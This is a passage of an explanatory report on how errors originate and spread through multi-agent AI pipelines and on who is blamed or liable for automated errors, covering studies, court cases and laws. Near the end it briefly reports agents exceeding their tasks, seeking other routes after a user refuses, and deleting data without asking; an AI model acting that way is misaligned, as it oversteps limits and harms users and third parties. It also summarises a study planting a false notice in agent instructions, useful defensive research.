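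Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 10% afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after the first error. But the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to about 4.3, which makes the average accuracy per step 95.7%. Putting that average into the formula, which assumes errors are independent, would predict that only about 1% of runs are error-free. The formula would greatly overestimate how often runs go wrong, and the runs that did go wrong would contain many more errors than it predicts.

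### Whether reasoning models escape

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly did not show the effect in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in this mode and found them about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain why the errors had little influence.

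Even strong models can lose accuracy when they see a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of the small model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. On problems from the 2025 competition, GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82%.

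Telling the models that the solution they had been shown was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to a number puzzle and found that attempts made after seeing a wrong solution resembled it more closely than attempts made without it. This is a problem for agents that repeatedly revise their own work. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it revised, but more accurate when it solved each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer.

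### The amplification factor of a chain

When agents work in a chain, each can add errors or remove them. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, split each agent's answer into separate claims and scored them from 0 to 1 according to how poorly the evidence supported them. The average is the answer's error score, and the amplification factor compares the two ends of the chain:

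amplification factor = last agent's error score ÷ first agent's error score.

A factor above 1 means that the chain made the answer worse, and a factor below 1 means that it made the answer better. In 250 chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so

amplification factor = 0.272 ÷ 0.422 ≈ 0.64.

The factor was 0.84 in chains of two agents. Between one agent and the next, agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the unsupported claims and made 7.3% worse. But they also deleted some claims and mistakenly changed others that had been right, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the longer chains.

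The improvement is hard to attribute to the chain because each model apparently always held the same position. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment equals the average for first agents, and Llama 3's equals the average for third agents. Llama 3 might have scored better than GPT-5.3 even without seeing the earlier answers. When one model revised its own work, the score fell from 0.418 to 0.371, a factor of 0.89, so revision probably helps, but less than the factor of 0.64 suggests.

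The amplification factor also differs from gain, which compares the pipeline with the process it replaced. The lender's program that applied the misread income rule had a gain of 1,000 over a single clerk. If later agents corrected 36% of its wrong refusals, the chain's amplification factor would be 0.64, but its gain over the clerk would still be 640.

Other researchers use similar names for different measurements. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) sets error amplification at 1.0 for a single agent and reports 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator and 17.2 for agents working independently. These numbers compare ways of organizing agents, so they do not rule out a chain whose last answer is better than its first.

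### One planted error in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how an error spreads in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even though some of these teams included agents whose job was to review the work.

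When agents were arranged in a chain, the error spread from one agent to the next. When a central agent directed the others, the error spread to all of them once the central agent had accepted it. When every agent could read the others' messages, the error reached nearly all of them within about three messages.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In LangGraph, a framework with a central supervisor, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of agents on average. In CrewAI, which also has a central supervisor, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

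Xie and colleagues model the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts the error after reading one message that contains it. If *k* other agents hold the error and each gives the reader an independent chance to adopt it,

chance of adoption = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

For teams where all agents could read one another's messages, the best fit was β = 0.37. At that value, an agent has a 37% chance of adopting the error from one other agent, 75% from three and 90% from five. Repetition raises the chance even if all five agents got the error from the same source and so provide no new evidence.

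Agents can also drop an error. Xie and colleagues estimated the chance of this, δ, at only 0.025 per round for these teams. When each agent reads *k* others, a new error tends to spread if *k*β is greater than δ. With *k* = 3, β would have to be below about 0.008 to prevent this, which means an agent would adopt the error less than once in 120 exposures.

The test was hard because agents are supposed to trust their instructions and had little reason to doubt the notice. A person wrote the false notice, so the spread resembles amplification more than origination. When Xie and colleagues put a false claim into the conversation as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in under 12% of runs in most settings, but claims that appeared to be officially approved usually reached it.

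### Predicting the spread from single agents

Developers might be able to predict how a team of agents will behave from how each agent responds to errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this idea with a method called REPA. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error added, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They then combined the agents' responses along the routes that messages take.

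In a simplified version, suppose a researcher passes on 80% of an error in its input, an analyst 20%, and a writer who reads both of them 50%. If the researcher and the analyst receive the same error, and their effects on the writer add up, the predicted effect on the final text is

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The full method tracks four kinds of error at once and allows one kind to turn into another.

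Yu and colleagues compared REPA's predictions with measured effects for three language models and six ways of organising a team of agents. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put cases in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that related the original error directly to the final output and ignored the agents in between.

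REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of about 0.23 compared with 0.25 for the simpler method. A language model scored the changes, and the study checked its scoring, but not for the measurements behind these correlations. The method is therefore more useful for finding the weakest arrangement than for estimating how much harm an error will do. In one test, Yu and colleagues disabled parts of a team, which reduced accuracy from 0.32 to 0.17. They then allowed a single repair, and repairing the agent that REPA identified brought accuracy back to 0.31.

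### When agents correct errors

Among the coding agents that Zhao and colleagues studied, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, so success did not require avoiding every mistake. Warnings such as error messages appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one warning in 92% of the successful runs, but they did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of the failed runs. The failed tasks may also have been harder, so responding to warnings may not explain the whole difference in outcomes.

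Agents also correct one another better when some of them have sound information, so adding agents helps little if they all start from the same false document. When Yu and colleagues gave an error to a single agent, the team's accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, but it fell by 16 to 27 points when they put the same kind of error into material that all the agents shared.

An error is easier to correct while it is still in a form that somebody can check. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that turned company accounts into a report. In one case, the first agent's notes gave Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent calculated a percentage increase from the wrong figure, the third attributed the increase to supply problems, and the fourth approved that explanation. Without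 the original accounts, GPT-4o flagged 72% of the wrong figures in the first agent's output but only 51% in the last agent's.

Singh and Pawar then added simple programs that compared figures with reference data. With a check after every agent, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. The setup favoured early checks, because the final check could report an error but could not send the report back for correction.

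The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the checks had missed errors independently, only about 11% would have passed all three (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893), but 23% did. The later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found. In about a third of the cases where a check caught a wrong figure, the next agent left it out without supplying the correct one, so the report had a gap.

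## Who is blamed and who is liable

Finding the step where an error entered a pipeline does not settle who should answer for it. After an accident, people usually want to know what caused it, who deserves blame and who has to pay, and the answers can differ. An investigator trying to prevent a repeat looks for every necessary condition, including those nobody could have foreseen. Blame is a moral judgment that depends on what a person knew and could have done. Legal liability determines who bears the loss, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, such as an employer, who generally has to pay for the damage a careless employee does at work.

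People often confuse these questions. When Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error", it was naming a cause, but many readers probably thought it was assigning blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of what learning machines do. The argument's premise is that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control at first, then passes it to the user through operating instructions that describe what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, which candles are not supposed to do, the maker is responsible.

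A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The building's manager did not choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A machine that learns by trial and error will also make some errors even if its designers do their work well.

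Matthias's responsibility gap covers fewer cases than origination does. He thinks the programmer is always responsible for errors in a conventional program, written line by line. So there is no gap when the invented lender's program applies the clerk's misreading of "gross income", because people chose the rule and could have checked it. There is also no gap for Knight Capital's router, although nobody intended its trades. The income that a language model made up from a blurred pay slip is a better candidate, because the developers could not have learned by inspecting the model what it would do with that slip.

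But they could have known that language models sometimes invent facts. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge, because knowing how often lifts perform well does not rule out an error by a particular lift. This seems too strict, since people would rightly blame a haulage firm for neglecting the brakes on all its lorries, even if it couldn't predict which ones would crash. Matthias similarly accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning buyers of the dangers.

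The remaining gap consists of errors that happen even though everyone took reasonable care. Matthias compares them to the loss of a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different danger, that people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation.

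One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could not work as designed and the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

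French investigators criticised the warning systems and training as well as the crew, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish argues that automation left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then gave them control in an emergency. American aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software now does much of the flying.

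A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

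Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the public heard about these accidents only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent the harm.

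The idea applies to both of the lender's errors. The clerk misread the income rule, but the lender multiplied the mistake by copying the clerk's reading into software without checking it, so it would be unfair to blame the clerk for every wrong refusal. In the case of the blurred pay slip, suppose a loan officer has 30 seconds to approve each application that the language model fills in. If the borrower defaults, the lender can blame the officer who signed the application, although the officer had no time to open the pay slip.

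Elish describes public perceptions, mostly in the United States, not the law. A few famous accidents also can't show how often operators take undeserved blame.

### The organisation that deployed the system

A third view is that the organisation that chose, equipped and deployed a system should answer for it in either case. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the main legal arguments for this view in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, but do not fully commit to it. If an AI system is like an employee, its deployer should pay for its errors as an employer would. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software and then claiming that the software acted independently. If the system is more like a product, its maker can insure against the risk and spread the cost among customers. A California judge made this argument about product injuries in 1944.

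The lender chose to automate the clerk's rule and to use a model that did not stop when a slip was unreadable. On this view, the lender owes compensation in both cases, and a victim does not have to prove where the error came from.

| View | Misread income rule (amplification) | Income invented from a blurred slip (origination) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | No gap, because people set the rule and could have checked it | Possible gap, if everyone took reasonable care |
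| Moral crumple zone | The clerk may take the blame for the scale as well as the misreading | The officer who signed may take the blame for the figure |
| Deploying organisation answers | The lender pays | The lender pays |

These views are largely compatible because they address different questions. Matthias asks whom it is fair to blame, Elish describes whom people actually blame, and the deployer view is about who should bear the loss. A lender that took every precaution might deserve no blame for the invented income and still be the right party to pay for it.

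It can be harder to decide which organisation is the deployer. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent, the model and the hosting each came from a different company. PocketOS was using the agent, but it was also a victim, as were the car rental businesses that lost their bookings. A rule that the deployer pays would help the rental businesses, but PocketOS would then have to recover its own losses from its suppliers, and its contracts might not allow that.

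### Experiments on shared control

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver controlled the car, and a second driver was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Each driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated the drivers on scales from 0 to 100.

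When only one driver made a mistake, that driver's ratings were about 60 points higher in the first two studies, and it mattered little whether the driver was human or a machine. In crashes where the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
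|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Short descriptions, with single-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Repeat of study 4 with a nationally representative American sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Crashes in which both drivers erred are joint failures, because either driver could have saved the pedestrian. A machine seems to receive less blame when its partner is human. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver received a blame score of 68 when its partner was another machine but 57 when its partner was human, although it did the same thing in both cases.

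This supports Elish's idea, but the largest and most representative study found a difference of less than three points. Awad and Levine warn that juries might treat car manufacturers too leniently in such cases, but a difference that small would seldom change a verdict by itself.

### Whether people forgive machines less

Other research suggests that people judge errors by machines more harshly than errors by people. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) reviews why people prefer human judgment even when an algorithm is more accurate. One reason is "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a person's. In the best-known experiments (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

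Abandoning a formula after a conspicuous mistake can lead to more errors. In the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, the formulas were right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%, according to a passage by Sunstein quoted in Conversable Economist. At those rates, a hospital that went back to relying on clinicians would go from 27 errors per 100 cases to 32.

The findings on algorithm aversion don't necessarily conflict with those on cars, because experiments on algorithm aversion mostly measure whom people would trust next time, whereas Awad and Levine asked about blame for an accident that had already happened. Results also vary among studies of blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, and another in which they blamed a person and a robot about equally.

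### Who chose the harmful act

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the distinction between amplification and origination. British and American participants read about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. In one version the user ordered the hacking, while in another the user only asked the system to make money and the system chose to hack. Just over 50 people read each of the first three versions in the table, and about 80 read the last.

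| Version | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders hacking and the person does it | 87 | 57 |

The difference of 39 points in the top row is large, at 0.96 standard deviations of the gap between each participant's two ratings. The reversed difference in the second row is about half that size, at 0.48. People therefore seem to care who chose the harmful act. But even when the AI chose it, they gave the user, who had made an innocent request, a score of 50. In the last row, people also judged a human who followed orders more harshly than an AI that did the same.

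How a story describes the system can change who gets the blame. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the innocent request was the same. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the ratings for the user, but hardly changed those for the AI. An incident report that lists many components might therefore make the user look less culpable, even if it adds no facts about what the user did.

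All of these stories involved a deliberate crime, so they are an imperfect guide to blame for mistakes. Someone who orders a theft deserves blame in a way that a clerk who misreads a rule does not.

### Where blame goes when the AI cannot take it

A court can't order an AI system to pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people would otherwise place on the system. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, and each considered two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix a slow website on a server shared with a neighbour's electronics shop. The agent found the server full and deleted old records without asking, and most of them belonged to the shop.

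The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% of them gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked for a new division among the other three. The next table shows the answer three participants gave to a case about a leaked manuscript and the different ways they revised it.

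| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| The deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| All the other shares rise in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The victim and the user take more, the deployer less | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The choice affects how much money the victim receives. Many American states reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault. On a loss of $100,000, the victim could recover $90,000 under the first revision but only $75,000 under the last. In a state that bars compensation for victims who are even slightly at fault, the victim would get nothing under any of the revisions.

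Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) moved a noticeable part of it to the user or the victim. Some of this was only rescaling, since the shares had to total 100%. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only the answers that gave the victim or user more than a proportional share, the figure fell to 26 out of 95 (27%), which is the better measure of blame going to the wrong people.

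They propose that careless deployers and users should be jointly liable, so that a victim can collect the whole award from whichever can pay. This would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. The participants had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

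The Post Office Horizon scandal shows how much harm can follow when an organisation mistakes an error that originated in software for a human one. Self-employed operators called sub-postmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the company that became part of Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period they compared the money and stock in the branch with Horizon's total:

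shortfall = amount Horizon calculated − amount in the branch.

If a fault made Horizon's total too high, the branch appeared to have lost money when nothing was missing. For example, if an operator sent £5,000 to another branch and Horizon failed to record the transfer, the total would be £5,000 too high and the operator would seem to owe that amount.

The Post Office demanded that operators make up shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting system, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Seema Misra was pregnant when a court sent her to prison in 2010. Dillon reports more than 900 wrongful cases in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, after finding that the Post Office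 had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Where an operator had entered everything correctly, the false shortfall is a clear case of origination, because a paper ledger would not have produced it. In other cases, an operator's mistake may have combined with a software fault, which would be a joint failure.

The prosecutions also depended on a human error. Post Office staff and prosecutors treated Horizon's figure as proof that money was missing, much as Australian officials treated an average as proof of income under Robodebt. The operators were in a moral crumple zone, but they had even less control than the pilots in Elish's example because they could not see the faults or inspect the records that might have revealed them.

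### The presumption that computers work properly

English criminal law made it easier to convict them. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, according to SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025). Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

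Without the presumption, prosecutors might need an expert witness for every till receipt. But it leaves the defendant to find evidence of a fault, which the company that runs the system usually holds. A Horizon user could say that a figure was wrong but had little means of showing why.

Reliable software can also be a poor guide to what happened in a disputed case. Suppose 12,000 branches each submit accounts once a month, for a total of 144,000 accounts a year. If the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000, there will be about 14 false shortfalls a year. Suppose theft causes another 14. The software is right 99.99% of the time, but only half of the operators with a shortfall are thieves. A court that considers only the software's overall accuracy would also convict the innocent half.

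Britain's Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), with responses due by 15 April 2025. Computer Weekly reported that the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, criticised a "blanket 'no questions asked' acceptance" of digital evidence. In September 2026 the ministry's website still listed the consultation as closed, without an outcome, so the presumption apparently remains in place.

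Restoring the old requirement would not be a simple solution. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it were out of date. It is hard to prove that a large system is working properly in every respect, and a language model can run exactly as designed and still invent a figure. It might be more workable to require whoever relies on the software to disclose its known faults and error records, and let the court decide whether they are relevant to the case.

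### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the airline's website correctly stated that Air Canada did not allow such claims after travel. When Moffatt applied for the reduced fare, the airline refused.

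Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

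Moffatt would have won whether the error originated in the software or with a person. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so a language model may have made up the policy, or an employee may have misunderstood it and typed the mistake into a script that the chatbot repeated. The decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is close to ordinary law on careless statements by a company's staff.

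### California's AB 316

A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from claiming as a defense that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI system that allegedly caused the harm.

These defendants are not automatically liable. Someone suing for negligence still has to show that the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm. The defendant can argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, so where an error originated can matter indirectly. The hypothetical lender could not escape a claim by blaming its language model for the figure on the blurred pay slip, but it could argue that it had no reason to expect such an error. That argument would be hard to sustain now that language models are widely known to invent facts.

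A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 assigns developers and deployers relative shares of fault in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. A court would have to decide, for example, how much of a biased loan refusal came from the developer's model and how much from the way the lender used it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

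The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

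A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how its ability to keep learning after sale affects this. The manufacturer may therefore have to pay even if it could not predict what the machine would learn, which gives a practical answer to Matthias's question about the lift. However, it may be able to avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

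The directive also addresses the difficulty of proving a defect, which defeated the sub-postmasters. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume it exists unless the company proves otherwise. This is nearly the opposite of the English presumption, although the directive's rule applies to compensation claims and the English one to criminal trials.

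The origin of the error matters more here than in *Moffatt*. An agent that deletes files without instruction may well be defective, while one that deletes files its user mistakenly named may be working as it should. A court could still find the second agent unsafe if it gave no warning of an obvious danger.

The directive would not help most victims in the cases described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. PocketOS lost business data, Citigroup and Knight lost money in trading, and Robodebt's victims paid false debts. An applicant wrongly refused a loan would also have to rely on other laws.

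| Rule | What the claimant must show | Does the origin of the error matter? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A false statement that the company took too little care to prevent | No |
| California's AB 316 | Whatever the ordinary law requires, such as negligence | Autonomy is no defence, but foreseeability can matter |
| Colorado's law | Unlawful discrimination in which an automated system played a material part | Yes, when the court divides fault between developer and deployer |
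| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect that caused one of the listed kinds of harm | Partly, because a sound product can carry out a user's mistake |

The SEC's sanctions on Knight also did not depend on where the error originated, because they were based on the firm's missing controls. Such rules let a victim or a regulator succeed without reconstructing what happened inside the software, but they also give the parties less reason to find out. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt although nobody had publicly established why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Correcting that answer would have protected later customers if it came from a script, but if a language model composed it, the chatbot could still have made up other policies.

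## Which kinds of oversight catch which errors

A court can award compensation without finding out how an error arose, but a company that wants to prevent the next error has to match its controls to the kind of error, because a control that works well against one kind can be useless against another. For example, the invented lender could compare every income in its program with the figure on the application form. This would catch the clerk's "3.400", which the program read as 3.4, but not the clerk's misreading of "gross income", because a program can copy every figure correctly and still apply the wrong rule.

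### Matching controls to errors

| How the error arises | Control | How the control works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a slip before anyone can stop it | Hard limit | The system rejects any order above a fixed total, and the user cannot override it | Slips below the limit |
| Software applies a mistaken rule to many cases | Staged release | The program decides a few cases first, and someone checks them | Mistakes that the checker shares |
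| A change activates a latent fault | Comparing outputs with inputs, and deleting unused code | A separate program stops the system if it sends out more than customers ordered | Wrong inputs |
| Programs react to one another | Pause set outside any one program | An exchange stops all trading in a share at once | Harm that builds up slowly |
| A model is wrong or misused | Independent validation | People who did not build the model test it and compare its predictions with outcomes | Outcomes nobody sees, such as wrongful refusals |
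| An agent guesses or exceeds its task | Narrow permissions, recorded sources and reversible actions | The service refuses or delays the action, or the harness rejects a fact that has no source | Harmful actions within the agent's permissions |

A hard limit has to apply to the right total. A $500 million limit on a whole basket of shares would have stopped Citigroup's $444 billion order. It would also have stopped an extra zero that turned $58 million into $580 million, but not a digit swap that turned it into $85 million.

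Staged release suits a mistaken rule, because such a rule goes wrong in the same way again and again. Suppose the lender lets its new program decide only 200 files on the first day, and a supervisor decides 30 of them again from the original documents. The misreading changes one decision in ten, so the chance that the supervisor sees at least one wrong decision is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

By then the program has wrongly refused about 20 people instead of 2,000. But a supervisor who learned the rule from the same clerk has no chance of catching the error.

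Deleting unused code removes a latent fault before anything can activate it, but only if engineers know the code is there. Comparing outputs with inputs, as Knight Capital could have done with its router, can catch the resulting errors even if engineers don't know about the code.

In the Flash Crash, trading firms' private pauses drove buyers away from the market. Only someone who can see all the orders, such as an exchange, can pause a market without doing this. No exchange oversees the 25 lenders whose models overvalue the same houses, but a regulator could ask all of them to value the same sample of houses, then compare the average with later sale prices.

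The three controls on agents act at different moments. If the lender's harness rejects any income that isn't linked to a legible line on a pay slip, the invented 3,400 never enters the application. A narrow permission acts later, when the agent requests an action from a service, and a delay before deletion acts later still. None of them keeps an agent to its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described agents that did more than they had been asked to do while staying within their permissions. Agents also look for another way to proceed when a user refuses a request.

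### Reviewing at machine speed

Many companies rely mainly on people to catch what these controls miss. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% depended primarily on human evaluation. A person who must approve each decision before it takes effect is called a human in the loop. The number of reviewers this requires is

reviewers = decisions per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer works per day.

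The table applies this to the lender's 20,000 files a day, assuming that each reviewer spends seven hours a day on reviews.

| What the staff review | Files per day | Time per file | Reviewers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, thoroughly | 20,000 | 10 minutes | 476 |
| Every file, briefly | 20,000 | 30 seconds | 24 |
| One file in ten, thoroughly | 2,000 | 10 minutes | 48 |
| A small random sample, thoroughly | 300 | 10 minutes | 7 |

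People cannot individually approve every action in faster systems. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so if each approval took ten seconds, the firm would have needed 15,000 people approving trades at once.

A sample of 300 files is enough to catch an error that repeats often. If the misread rule affects one file in ten, about 30 of the sampled files will contain the error, and correcting the rule fixes all the rest. If the language model invents an income on one file in 1,000, the chance that the sample includes any of these files is only about 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), and finding one does not correct the others. Amplified errors often repeat and invented facts are often scattered, but there are exceptions. Citigroup's amplified error happened once, and a coding fault that drops second incomes creates an error on every file with two jobs.

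Reviewers can also concentrate on doubtful cases, if the system is good at identifying them. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At the lender, that difference would be 1,920 files a day, the work of about 46 reviewers.

### What policies expect of human reviewers

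Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The documents took three approaches to this oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
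| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything |
| Emphasise the discretion of human staff | 14 | People are poor at judging when to overrule an algorithm |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None of the documents defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or do little good |

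Human reviewers make mistakes both when they accept automated outputs and when they overrule them. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial. This has increased detention and, in some places, widened racial disparities.

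Green's second criticism is that requiring human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff, much as Elish describes. Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

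Such a review could stop an amplified error before any software copies it. Robodebt's officials, for example, would have had to defend averaging in public. But a review depends on people giving it honest evidence, and an official misled the Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt.

### When staff overruled a faulty score

The best evidence for human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk to the children in each report from 1 to 20. The tool flagged some high-risk reports for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report without investigating it.

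The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and compared them with what the staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Later outcomes supported their choices, as social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

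Staff resisted many errors, but they still investigated most of the cases the tool had wrongly flagged. Some of those investigations were probably justified, because staff had to consider more than the score. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, which limited the harm from following them.

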